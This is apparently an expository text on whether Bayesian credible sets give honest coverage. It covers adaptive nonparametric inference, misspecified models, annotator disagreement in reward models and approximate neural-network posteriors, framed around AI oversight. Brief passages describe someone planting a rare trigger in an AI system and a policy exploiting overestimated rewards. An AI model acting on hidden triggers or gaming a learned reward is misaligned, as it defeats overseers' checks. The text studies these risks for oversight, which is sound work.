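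This argument doesn't rely on a prior, so it applies to every method, Bayesian or not. Cai and Low (2004), in *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, later gave sharp lower bounds on the expected length of adaptive intervals and built procedures that come within a constant factor of them. Nickl (2015), in a published discussion of Szabó and colleagues' paper, explains the limit as a testing problem. An honest adaptive set would give us a test of whether the function belongs to the smoother class, and no reliable test of this exists over the full class.

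Low's abstract mentions an exception for classes with a known shape, where adaptive intervals can shrink faster. Balls around a whole function can also adapt to smoothness levels between some $\beta_0$ and $2\beta_0$, but the analyst must know $\beta_0$ and a bound on the function's size. Szabó and colleagues call this kind of adaptation "somewhat theoretical."

### A function with gaps

Since no procedure can succeed everywhere, Szabó and colleagues asked where the standard empirical Bayes one fails. Let $\hat\theta$ be the posterior mean under the chosen $\hat\alpha$, and let $r(\hat\alpha)$ be the radius of the 95% credible ball around it. They study

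$$\hat C_n(L)=\{\theta:\ \|\theta-\hat\theta\|\le L\,r(\hat\alpha)\},$$

where $L$ is an inflation factor. With $L=1$ this is the ordinary credible ball.

They prove their negative theorem by constructing a single function that the ball misses at infinitely many sample sizes. Its coefficients satisfy $\theta_i^2=M i^{-1-2\beta}$, which gives it smoothness $\beta$, except in long runs where they are zero. With $n$ observations, the data can resolve roughly the first $N=n^{1/(1+2\beta)}$ coefficients. For a rapidly growing sequence of sample sizes, one of the runs ends at $N$. The last stretch of resolvable coefficients is then all zeros, as it nearly would be for a much smoother function, so $\hat\alpha$ comes out too large. This makes the ball too small, and the posterior mean largely leaves out the full-sized coefficients that begin at $N$.

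Coverage tends to zero along these sample sizes. The runs get relatively longer as $n$ grows, so every fixed $L$ eventually fails, and so does an $L$ that grows slowly enough. At sample sizes in between, coverage of the same function may be adequate. Szabó and colleagues describe the resulting uncertainty statements as "gross and haphazard."

The simulations use an indirect version of the model, in which the $i$-th coefficient appears in the data multiplied by $1/(\pi(i-\tfrac12))$. For a well-behaved function with $\theta_i=i^{-3/2}\sin i$, the plotted credible sets cover well at sample sizes up to $10^{10}$, even with $L=1$. The badly behaved function has coefficients 8, 2 and −2 at positions 1, 3 and 50. Its remaining nonzero coefficients begin beyond position $2^{64}$, so in practice it is a sum of three waves. At some sample sizes, the posterior mean is far from this function while the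 credible set is very narrow.

The wave at position 50 produces a signal of about 0.013 in the data. At $n=1{,}000$ the noise has standard deviation 0.032, so the signal is 0.4 standard deviations and can't be distinguished from noise. It rises to about 3 standard deviations at $n=60{,}000$ and about 9 at $n=500{,}000$. Until the wave is visible, the data look like they came from a function with only two slow waves.

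### Polished tails

Szabó and colleagues then prove that the procedure is honest once such functions are excluded. A truth satisfies their *polished tail* condition if, for fixed constants $L_0$, $N_0$ and $\rho\ge2$,

$$\sum_{i\ge N}\theta_i^2\ \le\ L_0\sum_{N\le i\le\rho N}\theta_i^2\quad\text{whenever }N\ge N_0 .$$

The left side sums the squared coefficients from position $N$ onward, and the right side uses only the block just after $N$. The condition thus requires that block to hold at least a fraction $1/L_0$ of the remaining sum. If $\theta_i^2=i^{-3}$ and $\rho=2$, the block from $N$ to $2N$ holds about three quarters of the remaining sum, so any $L_0$ slightly above 4/3 is enough. If the coefficients from $N$ to $2N$ are all zero but some later ones are not, the right side is zero and the condition fails for every $L_0$.

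Earlier work by other statisticians used *self-similar* truths, for which each block must hold at least a fixed fraction of the largest amount that smoothness $\beta$ allows. Every self-similar truth has a polished tail, but some truths with polished tails are not self-similar. The polished-tail condition also has the advantage of not referring to $\beta$.

The positive theorem says that for any $A$, $L_0$ and $N_0$ there is an $L$ for which

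$$\inf_{\theta\ \text{polished}}P_\theta\big(\theta\in\hat C_n(L)\big)\to1 .$$

For polished truths, $\hat\alpha$ falls with high probability between two bounds that differ by at most a multiple of $1/\log n$. Between these bounds, the bias, the random error of the posterior mean and the radius are of the same order, so multiplying the radius by a constant makes the ball large enough to cover the truth. The radius still shrinks at the best rate for each smoothness level up to $A$.

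The theorem shows that a suitable $L$ exists, but Nickl considers it a practical drawback that nobody knows how to choose $L$ in an application. The theorem is also asymptotic, and how large $n$ must be depends on $N_0$.

The three-wave function shows how much that can matter. If we drop the undetectable coefficients beyond $2^{64}$, it satisfies the polished tail condition with $\rho=2$, $L_0=1$ and $N_0=25$. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage for large enough $n$, but this doesn't help at $n=1{,}000$, where the wave at position 50 can't yet be detected. With $N_0=4$ the function would violate the condition, since the coefficients from 4 to 8 are all zero. An analyst with a fixed dataset has to judge which $N_0$ is plausible, and the data can't be used to determine it.

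Nickl also shows that the polished tail condition is stronger than necessary. He and Szabó used another method to obtain honest adaptive balls when the signal can accumulate over much wider blocks, from $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ to $N$. For $\beta=1$, any $\varepsilon$ below 0.4 is enough. At $N=10{,}000$ the block could start near position 250, whereas the polished tail condition with $\rho=2$ uses only a block whose last index is twice its first. But no method works over a wide range of smoothness levels if $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/2.

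### Are the bad truths rare enough to ignore?

Szabó and colleagues give three reasons to regard the excluded functions as few. The topological reason depends on how we measure distance. Under the sum of squared differences, self-similar and excluded functions both lie arbitrarily close to every function in the class, because changing a function's far tail is enough to turn one kind into the other. In a finer topology that takes smoothness into account, the functions that aren't self-similar are nowhere dense, which means every small region contains a smaller one that is free of them.

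Their minimax argument compares how hard estimation is with and without the bad functions. Restricting the class to self-similar truths changes the smallest achievable worst-case error only by a constant factor. In the Sobolev classes of the previous section, keeping only truths with polished tails lowers this error by at most a logarithmic factor. Excluding the bad functions therefore doesn't make the problem easy.

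The Bayesian reason for accepting the polished tail condition is that every one of the priors gives probability one to functions that satisfy it. The paper concludes that anyone who believes one of these priors also accepts the condition. But the probability is one only if $N_0$ can be arbitrarily large. The tail of a draw from the prior is almost surely polished from some position on, and that position may lie far beyond what the data can resolve.

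These arguments are reasonable if the function arises without regard to the method, but much weaker against an adversary. Someone who plants a rare trigger in an AI system doesn't draw the system's behavior from a prior, and bad functions aren't hard to pick on purpose just because they form a nowhere dense set. The ordinary distance is more relevant here, and by that measure there are bad functions as close as we like to any good one. The minimax result doesn't help either, since it concerns how hard estimation is, not how often bad functions occur. An appeal to the prior is circular when the overseer is trying to check the prior itself.

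An optimizer chooses where to evaluate the true function, though not the function itself, so it can exploit an error that is small on average but concentrated in one place. Szabó and colleagues' ball doesn't rule out such errors because, as Ghosal pointed out in his discussion, closeness in the sum-of-squares sense doesn't imply closeness at any particular point.

Low and Ma (2015), in another of the discussions, tested this by simulation. They took 2,000 draws from the empirical Bayes posterior, kept the 95% closest to the mean, and formed a band from the highest and lowest values at each point. They ran 500 repetitions for each of five functions. For four of them, the band contained the entire function in at least 93% of repetitions. The fifth was flat apart from a triangular bump over a tenth of the interval.

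| Flat function with a bump | $n=1{,}024$ | $n=8{,}192$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ball | 98% | 88% |
| Empirical Bayes band contains the whole function | 55% | below 40% |
| Non-Bayesian adaptive band contains the whole function | 91% | 30% |

Coverage got worse with eight times as much data, while the maximum width of the empirical Bayes band halved. The non-Bayesian band did no better at the larger sample size, which fits Low's limit. That band is designed to let small parts of the function fall outside it. Low and Ma judged that the empirical Bayes band performed quite well by that standard, because in 95% of repetitions it missed the function on no more than about 4% of the interval.

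For a picture of the overall curve, this is a fair standard. For an overseer whose policy is searching for overestimated rewards, those 4% may be the only part that matters. (This is an inference. The simulation has no optimizer in it.)

Rousseau (2015), also in the discussion, however, writes that it seems better to be "slightly dishonest", starting from sets of the best size and then working out for which functions they are honest. In the spike example, full honesty requires an interval more than four times as long, even where no spike exists. An overseer who insisted on full honesty might penalize or defer on nearly everything. Rousseau's position is convincing where an analyst can describe the excluded functions and has some reason to think they don't occur, but both are hard with a reward model.

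### Other priors and other models

Rousseau notes that the same function can satisfy the polished tail condition in one set of basis functions and violate it in another. Castillo (2015) adds that the basis tied to the model may not suit the problem at hand. Szabó and colleagues reply that good behavior is relative to a method, and that the prior already fixes the basis. But an analyst still has to justify the basis as well as the condition.

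They also extend their theorem to priors with a fixed $\alpha$ and a scale $\tau$ learned from the data. Inflated sets again cover every polished truth but can be unnecessarily large if the truth is much smoother than the prior. For the function's value at a single point, the automatic choice of $\alpha$ can make the prior too smooth. Szabó found that subtracting 1/2 from $\hat\alpha$ preserves coverage in the worst case, although they say many truths may not need this.

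Rousseau and Szabo (2016), in *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors*, go well beyond the white-noise model. A *sieve prior* first chooses a model size $k$, such as the number of bins in a histogram, and then the parameters of a model of that size. The data determine which sizes get most of the weight. Let $b(k)$ be the squared distance between the truth and the closest member of model $k$. The general polished tail condition is

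$$b(R_0k)\le\tau\,b(k)\qquad\text{for } k_0\le k\le k_n,$$

with an integer $R_0>1$ and some $\tau<1$. Here $k_n$ is the smallest size at which $b(k)$ falls to $k(\log n)/n$, roughly the error from estimating $k$ parameters. If $R_0=2$ and $\tau=0.9$, every doubling of the model has to remove at least a tenth of the remaining squared error. A truth violates this if extra parameters bring almost no improvement for a long stretch and then suddenly a lot.

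Under this condition and several technical ones, suitably inflated credible sets have honest coverage for both empirical and hierarchical Bayes, and their size is close to the best possible. The theorem applies to regression, density estimation and classification. It's the closest of these results to ordinary machine learning, where developers also let the data guide the size of a model, but its examples don't include neural networks. To apply the theorem to a reward model, someone would have to show that a large enough increase in the size of the network always removes a fixed share of the remaining error. A rare behavior that appears only above some size would be a reason to doubt this.

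### Exact coverage by a different measure of distance

The theorems so far give conservative sets, whose coverage tends to 100%. Castillo and Nickl (2013), in *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise*, obtain exactly 95% by changing the measure of distance. Written for our model, with the index starting at 2, it is

$$\|\theta\|_H^2=\sum_{i\ge2}\frac{\theta_i^2}{i\,(\log i)^{2\delta}},\qquad\delta>\tfrac12 .$$

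The noise has variance $1/n$ in every coordinate, so its ordinary sum of squares is infinite. With these weights the sum is finite and of order $1/n$, as in a problem with finitely many parameters. The posterior approaches a normal distribution in this weaker sense for a wide range of priors, as long as the true coefficients are at most a constant multiple of the prior's standard deviations. Castillo and Nickl call this the weak Bernstein–von Mises phenomenon. It implies that a 95% credible ball in this distance has coverage tending to exactly 95%, without an inflation factor. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) presents the result as part of the standard theory.

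The drawback is that rapid variation gets very little weight. With $\delta=1$, a squared error at position 1,000 has about 1/50,000 of the weight of the same error at position 2. The ball therefore contains functions that are arbitrarily far from its center in the ordinary sense. Castillo and Nickl get a usefully small set by keeping only the functions in the ball that satisfy a smoothness bound, with the smoothness level fixed in advance. This set shrinks at nearly the best rate, but the analyst again relies on knowing the smoothness.

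Ray removes that requirement for the empirical Bayes procedure of 2015 and keeps exact coverage, but has to assume self-similarity, which excludes functions that "statistically look smoother than they actually are." Ray also illustrates a related kind of set, the multiscale set from a 2014 paper by Castillo and Nickl, which limits errors at many scales at once. In all four examples, which used a density with a sharp peak and sample sizes between 1,000 and 10,000, this set contained the true density. A standard credible band did worse at the peak, where the multiscale set was widest. Changing the set's shape can therefore help with a feature that the data reveal.

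Szabó and colleagues admire this work but object that it "explains away bias", and they doubt that it solves the nonparametric problem. Castillo answers that the original papers made no claim about unknown smoothness, and that the trade-off between bias and variance enters when one estimates the smoothness. Both sides are right, but about different quantities. Castillo and Nickl prove exact coverage for smooth averages of the function, which some fixed priors also achieve. Their theorem doesn't apply to the function's value at a single point, such as the score of one response, and they say their method can't relax this restriction.

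### Rare exceptions in a reward function

Two recent papers work within Low's limit. *Hyperparameter Selection via Early Stopping for Bayesian Semilinear PDEs* (2025) uses a stopping rule to learn the scale of the prior in models based on differential equations, and proves that coverage tends to 100%. The proof applies only to truths whose coefficients follow an exact power law, so it excludes truths with gaps in their coefficients. *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) estimates many separate effects at once and aims only for coverage averaged over the prior, which it describes as more relevant in many applications than coverage for any specific effect. Neither result changes the coverage an overseer can expect for one fixed truth.

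Suppose a reward function varies smoothly over almost all responses but drops sharply in a few narrow regions, none of which appears in the recorded comparisons. Nobody has proved a coverage theorem for this case, so the following is an inference. A method that learns smoothness from the data would choose a smooth prior to fit the ordinary responses and apply it everywhere, so its uncertainty could be small inside the narrow regions too. More comparisons of ordinary responses would shrink the stated uncertainty further without correcting the error. Low and Ma's bump example is somewhat similar, although its data included the bump.

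The white-noise model is an imperfect analogy for preference data. It provides a noisy observation of every coefficient, whereas preference data may contain nothing from a region, which makes an exception there even harder to detect. However, some models become less certain far from their training data and might flag an unfamiliar response. They would miss an exceptional response that resembled ordinary ones in every feature they use.

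An overseer can at least bound how common an unseen exception could be. If a type of response has probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so for $n=100{,}000$ the bound on $p$ is about 0.003%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, treat the harder problem of bounding the largest probability among all types not yet seen. They apply their method to a police investigation of a Mafia-type organization, to assess whether a large branch remains undiscovered. Existing bounds hold for every distribution but are very wide. Colombi and colleagues derive tighter credible bounds and prove that their coverage is asymptotically valid under assumptions they describe as mild.

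Such a bound limits how often an exception occurs, but not how low the true reward is when it does. It also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. A search through ten million responses from that distribution would turn up an exception of probability 0.003% about 300 times. If the learned reward is too high for those responses, selection will favor them, and training on the learned reward will make them more common. More data of the same kind would only lower the bound in proportion to $1/n$, so the overseer also needs comparisons from the responses that the optimized policy produces.

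## Checking the posterior when no member of the model is true

The white-noise calculations assumed that the data came from the model, so a poorly chosen prior was the only possible fault. Under *misspecification*, no member of the model generates the data, so there is no true parameter. The posterior usually concentrates on the *pseudo-true value* $\theta^*$, the parameter whose distribution is closest to the true one. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the true density to the model's density, averaged over data from the true distribution.

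When no member of the model is true, a credible interval can fail in two ways. It can have the right center but the wrong width, and so miss $\theta^*$ too often or too rarely. Or it can cover $\theta^*$ as often as it should, but $\theta^*$ is not what the overseer wants to know. Better statistical methods can correct the width, but the second problem usually calls for different data.

### Intervals with the wrong width

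Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for wrong models. It involves two matrices, both averages over the true distribution of the data:

$$V=-\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2\log p_{\theta^*}(X)\big],\qquad D=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p_{\theta^*}(X)\,\nabla\log p_{\theta^*}(X)^{\top}\big].$$

$V$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around $\theta^*$, and $D$ measures how much its slope varies from one observation to the next. The theorem says that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered at the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_n$, with covariance

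$$\tfrac1n V^{-1}.$$

Over repeated datasets, however, $\hat\theta_n$ scatters around $\theta^*$ with covariance

$$\tfrac1n V^{-1}DV^{-1},$$

which statisticians call the *sandwich covariance*. In a correct model $V$ and $D$ both equal the Fisher information, and the two expressions agree. In a wrong model they generally differ, and more data don't bring them together. As Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, put it, credible sets in this situation are in general not valid confidence sets, even asymptotically.

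The conditions on the prior and smoothness are much the same as for a correct model. The closest parameter must also be unique, and the posterior must concentrate around it at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

With a single parameter, the theorem gives a simple formula for the coverage of a 95% credible interval in large samples:

$$2\Phi\big(1.96\sqrt{V/D}\,\big)-1 .$$

Suppose an analyst estimates a mean and assumes that each observation has variance 1, but the variance is really 4. Then $V=1$ and $D=4$. The interval is half as wide as it should be and covers the mean in only 67% of datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart vary the true variance in this example to show that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

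Binary preference labels can't have this exact problem, because the variance of a yes-or-no label follows from its probability. If the labels are independent and the model has their probabilities right, the posterior's width is right too. Dependence between labels is a more likely problem. For example, an annotator who likes long answers will favor them in every comparison, so that annotator's labels will be correlated.

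Suppose each annotator gives 20 labels, and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation 0.1. If one label has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of an annotator's labels has variance

$$20\sigma^2+20\cdot19\cdot0.1\,\sigma^2=20\sigma^2\times2.9 .$$

Survey statisticians call the factor 2.9 the *design effect*. A model that treats the labels as independent has $D=2.9\,V$, where $D$ now includes the covariances between labels, and its 95% intervals have 75% coverage. The 10,000 labels from 500 annotators contain as much information as about 3,450 independent ones. If 50 annotators had given 200 labels each, the stated intervals would have the same width, but the design effect would be 20.9 and coverage would fall to 33%.

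Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, prove a general version of the theorem that allows dependent observations like these. They stress that the resulting credible sets can be overconfident or conservative.

A posterior interval can be too wide when the statistical model is wrong. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often people prefer a new AI model's answers to an old one's, and always collects equal numbers of labels on coding and medicine. If 95% of people prefer the new model on coding and 5% on medicine, the overall rate is 50%, and an analyst who ignores the topics assigns each label a variance of 0.25. But each topic's share of the sample is fixed, so only the variance within each topic matters, which is 0.0475. The analyst's interval is therefore 2.3 times as wide as necessary and covers the true rate in more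 than 99.99% of datasets.

Bochkina notes that the sandwich covariance is also a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator of $\theta^*$ when the true model is unknown. A posterior with a smaller variance is therefore narrower than the data can support. The sandwich can be estimated from the data, but in the annotator example this requires a record of who gave each label, because otherwise the analyst can't tell whether the labels came from 50 annotators or 500.

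Sometimes the only problem is the width of the credible sets. Koers and colleagues study models in which the exact likelihood is impractical to compute, so the analyst replaces it with a normal distribution that has the correct mean and covariance. They prove that the pseudo-true value then equals the true value, but credible sets may still not have the stated coverage. The problem that motivated them comes from cosmology, where published error bars for the universe's expansion rate don't overlap.

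### The wrong target

Now suppose the model has the noise right, but annotators overrate confident-sounding answers by 0.1 on a scale where a single rating has standard deviation 1. If the answer's true quality is $\theta_0$, the ratings average $\theta_0+0.1$, and the posterior concentrates there. With a nearly flat prior, the 95% interval is the average rating plus or minus $1.96/\sqrt n$, and it contains $\theta_0$ with probability

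$$\Phi(1.96-0.1\sqrt n)-\Phi(-1.96-0.1\sqrt n).$$

| Ratings $n$ | Half-width of the 95% interval | Coverage of $\theta_0+0.1$ | Coverage of the true quality $\theta_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 95% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 95% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 95% | about 0% |

With a fixed bias, collecting more data makes coverage worse because the interval keeps shrinking around the wrong value. A smaller bias only delays this. With a bias of 0.01, coverage falls to about 50% by 38,000 ratings. A wrong noise variance, in contrast, leaves coverage at 67% however large the sample gets.

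This bias can't be detected from the ratings, because they look exactly like unbiased ratings of an answer whose quality is $\theta_0+0.1$. The model is correctly specified, in that one of its members generates the data, but it is a mistake to read its parameter as the answer's quality. Here $V=D$, so the sandwich covariance changes nothing, and predictions of held-out ratings will look excellent because those ratings have the same bias. Detecting the bias requires another measurement of quality, such as an expert audit that doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds.

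Other ways of computing the posterior have the same limitation. Bagging averages the posteriors from many resampled datasets, which changes their spread but not the value they center on. Variational Bayes, a common approximation, replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this approximation also centers on the parameter value whose distribution diverges least from the true one.

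Bochkina observes that people working with misspecified models usually assume $\theta^*$ is the quantity of interest, and that this is often true by construction in machine learning. The assumption is reasonable if the goal is to predict the next label, but an overseer usually wants to know whether an answer is good or an action harmful, and the labels are only evidence about that.

### Annotators who disagree

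The last example had at least one true quality. When annotators want different things, it is less clear what the right score would be.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received. A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it has to combine the hidden contexts. The paper proves that it does so by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give every option any score.

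Suppose 51% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each of the others with 51% of the vote. Response b gets 49% against a but 100% against c, so its average is 74.5%, compared with 51% for a and 24.5% for c. The reward model therefore scores b highest, although most annotators rank a first.

The table shows what happens when we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these preferences, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

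| Comparison | Share of annotators | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 51% | 33% |
| b preferred to c | 100% | 82% |
| a preferred to c | 51% | 69% |

No set of scores can reproduce the middle column. If b is far better than c, and a is only slightly better than c, then b must be better than a on a single scale. The fit is a compromise, and the posterior concentrates around that compromise. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair and a nearly flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the probability that a beats b is about 33% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, which excludes the recorded share of 51%.

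This error is easier to detect than the fixed bias because comparing the fitted probabilities with the recorded shares exposes it. The comparison requires many labels for each pair of responses. If each pair has only one label, an overseer would have to group similar pairs to calculate a share.

The pseudo-true ranking also depends on which comparisons people made. If the dataset contained only a and b, a would rank first with 51%. Adding c reverses their order, even though nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority here claimed to prefer c to b, the averages would be 51% for a, 50% for c and 49% for b, and a would win.

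Which response is best depends on the definition of "best". Majority rule picks a. Borda count picks b, which nobody ranks last, while 49% of annotators rank a last. For a particular user, the best response depends on the user's group. An overseer has to choose one of these definitions before asking about coverage, because the same credible interval can be right under one and wrong under another.

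One common choice is *expected utility*, the average benefit over everyone affected. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks options by expected utility if the deviations from each option's average are independent, follow the same distribution for every option and satisfy a mild further condition. This fails when one group cares much more than others about a particular option. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

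They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by expected utility, even from unlimited comparisons. Suppose 80% of the users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10, for an average gain of 1.2. If the 20% gain only 2, the average is a loss of 0.4. In both cases, 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grant.

The data have the same distribution in both cases, so a 95% interval with honest coverage must contain 1.2 in 95% of datasets and −0.4 in 95%. It must then contain both values in at least 90% of datasets, however many comparisons there are. A credible interval that keeps shrinking as comparisons accumulate therefore can't have honest coverage of the average benefit. An overseer could legitimately narrow the interval with data on how much people gain or lose, which comparisons don't record.

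Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number, so that the spread represents disagreement between hidden contexts. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels indicate the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. They trained the reward models without indicating which criterion each label used. They then counted how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

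| Reward model trained on both kinds of labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score distribution, ranked by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score distribution, ranked by the lowest 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone didn't help, because the new model did worse than the standard one when its mean was used for ranking. The gain came from pessimism about responses on which the two kinds of labels conflicted. A second version, with normally distributed scores, improved less, from 25.1% to 20.3%. The experiment shows that the spread contains useful information about disagreement but didn't measure how often true scores fall above the 1% point.

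This spread reflects disagreement between people rather than epistemic uncertainty, and the difference matters for deferral. Another label helps if a score is uncertain because there are few labels. But when 51% of people want one thing and 49% another, one more person's answer is close to a coin flip, and someone has to decide whose preference should count.

### When the posterior doesn't settle on the best model

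In the cases so far, the posterior has at least concentrated around $\theta^*$. Even this can fail. The first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example. A model assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. The odds start even. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one.

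A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, occurs in 37% of runs of 100 tosses. With more tosses, the odds typically become even more extreme, but chance still determines which hypothesis they favor. The theorem on widths doesn't apply here because there is no unique closest parameter. An overseer who looked only at the posterior would see near-certainty. A guardrail that weighs a list of hypotheses can also produce this misleading near-certainty if the true hypothesis isn't on the list.

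In this example neither hypothesis was better than the other. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that a posterior can also fail to favor a member of the model that is clearly the best. They simulated a regression in which the outcome depends on four variables, and the model could use up to 50. A fair coin flip decided whether each data point followed the regression with some noise or had every variable and the outcome set to exactly zero.

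These zero points lie exactly on the true regression line. The model's only error is to assume the same amount of noise everywhere, when half the points here have none. It still contains the true regression line, and its best member correctly predicts its own average error.

The posterior nevertheless moved toward complicated models with many irrelevant variables. According to the 2014 version, the squared prediction error was about three times that of the best member until the sample reached about 100 points. The posterior was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave all points the same noise, standard Bayesian inference performed very well.

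The cause is that Bayes' rule favors whatever gives the observed data a high probability, which here differs from what the analyst wants. No single member of the model can match the true pattern of noise, which is small at zero and larger elsewhere. A mixture of many bad members can imitate it, because they all predict nearly the same outcome at zero and disagree elsewhere. The mixture therefore assigns the data a higher probability than the best single member does, even though its regression line is worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*.

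This can occur only if a mixture of the model's members can be closer to the truth than any single member. Grünwald and van Ommen call such misspecification "bad", and call it "benign" when mixing brings no such advantage. Ordinary linear regression can be misspecified in the bad way because a mixture of normal distributions usually isn't normal, and so falls outside the model.

Hypercompression should almost never happen if the model is right. In one run, after about 90 points, the mixture's advantage over the best member was so large that its probability under the model and prior was below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. A researcher can measure this advantage directly in a simulation, where the best member is known, but an analyst with real data needs an indirect sign, such as poor predictions from individual posterior draws alongside good predictions from their average.

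With 50 variables, the posterior recovered at very large sample sizes. With 100 it took much longer, and the results suggest that with an unlimited number it would never recover. Grünwald and van Ommen say they haven't proved this for regression, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that such a failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem. They also admit that they chose their example to be difficult. When the easy points also had a little noise, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. Giving the data less weight relative to the prior largely removed these problems, and the researchers cite several real datasets where this adjustment clearly improved on standard Bayesian inference.

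Preference data have a similar mix of easy and hard cases, since nearly everyone agrees on some comparisons and people split almost evenly on others. A reward model that allows for only one level of noise might therefore have the same trouble, but this is an inference from linear regression. If it does, the usual check against held-out labels could miss the problem, because the reward model's average predictions might look good even when most of the individual models being averaged are poor.

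## Checking the approximation to a neural network's posterior

A *Bayesian neural network* has a prior on its weights $w$, and its prediction for an input $x$ is an average over the posterior given the data $\mathcal D$:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw .$$

Even a small image classifier needs an approximation to this integral, so an overseer has to check whether the approximation matches the exact posterior and, separately, whether the exact posterior has good coverage. Even a perfect approximation has all the faults of the prior and the model. Errors in a poor approximation may happen to offset those faults and produce good coverage, but there is little reason to expect this to continue on new data.

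### How the approximations work

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* draws sets of weights from the posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high, gives the particle a random push and simulates its path. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run, the draws follow the exact posterior, but a finite run can miss regions of it, and no diagnostic can rule this out.

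For neural networks, the simpler family in *variational inference* (variational Bayes) is usually the *mean-field* family, which gives every weight its own independent normal distribution and so ignores correlations between weights. If two weights have a normal posterior with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the best mean-field approximation gives each a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}$, or 0.31. The approximation's 95% interval then contains only 34% of the exact posterior probability for a prediction that depends on the sum of the weights, but is 40% too wide and contains over 99% for one that depends on their difference. The same approximation can therefore be overconfident about one input and underconfident about another.

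The *Laplace approximation* finds the most probable weights and centers a normal distribution on them, using the curvature of the log posterior to set its spread. It can keep the correlations between weights, but the full curvature matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so people often keep only parts of it. The approximation also leaves out any other peak of the posterior. If two peaks have equal probability but give very different predictions, an interval based on one of them contains at most about half of the posterior probability.

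*Monte Carlo dropout* keeps dropout on after training and estimates uncertainty from the variation it causes in the network's outputs. Suppose a unit adds 10 to a score when it is on, and dropout turns it off 10% of the time. Its contribution has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, and neither number depends directly on how many examples the network was trained on. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier result that in linear models, with a fixed dropout rate and weight penalty, this uncertainty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

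For a *deep ensemble*, which is an ensemble of neural networks, whether the disagreement resembles a posterior depends on what varies between the members.

### When an ensemble's spread equals the posterior's

In the earlier example with one observation $X$, the posterior for $\theta$ has mean $X/2$ and variance $1/2$. If each ensemble member minimizes $(X-\theta)^2+\theta^2$, they all end at $X/2$ wherever they start, so the ensemble's spread is zero.

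Now give each member its own noise $\varepsilon$ and its own draw $\theta_0$ from the prior, both standard normal, and let it minimize

$$(X+\varepsilon-\theta)^2+(\theta-\theta_0)^2 .$$

The solution is $\theta=(X+\varepsilon+\theta_0)/2$, which has mean $X/2$ and variance $1/2$ across members. The members are exact draws from the posterior. They are also exact draws in any linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, if we weight the two terms by the noise and prior variances. Without $\varepsilon$, the variance halves and a 95% interval contains only 83% of the posterior probability.

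In one special case, random starting points alone make the ensemble members exact draws from the posterior. The model must be linear with more weights than observations, and the labels must have no noise. Each member must start at a draw from a prior that makes the weights independent and normal with equal variance, and fit the labels exactly by gradient descent without a penalty. Gradient descent then changes only the combinations of weights that the data determine. The other combinations keep their starting values, which are posterior draws because the posterior for these combinations equals the prior. If the labels are noisy, every member reproduces the same noisy labels, so the spread at the training points is zero even though the true values there remain uncertain.

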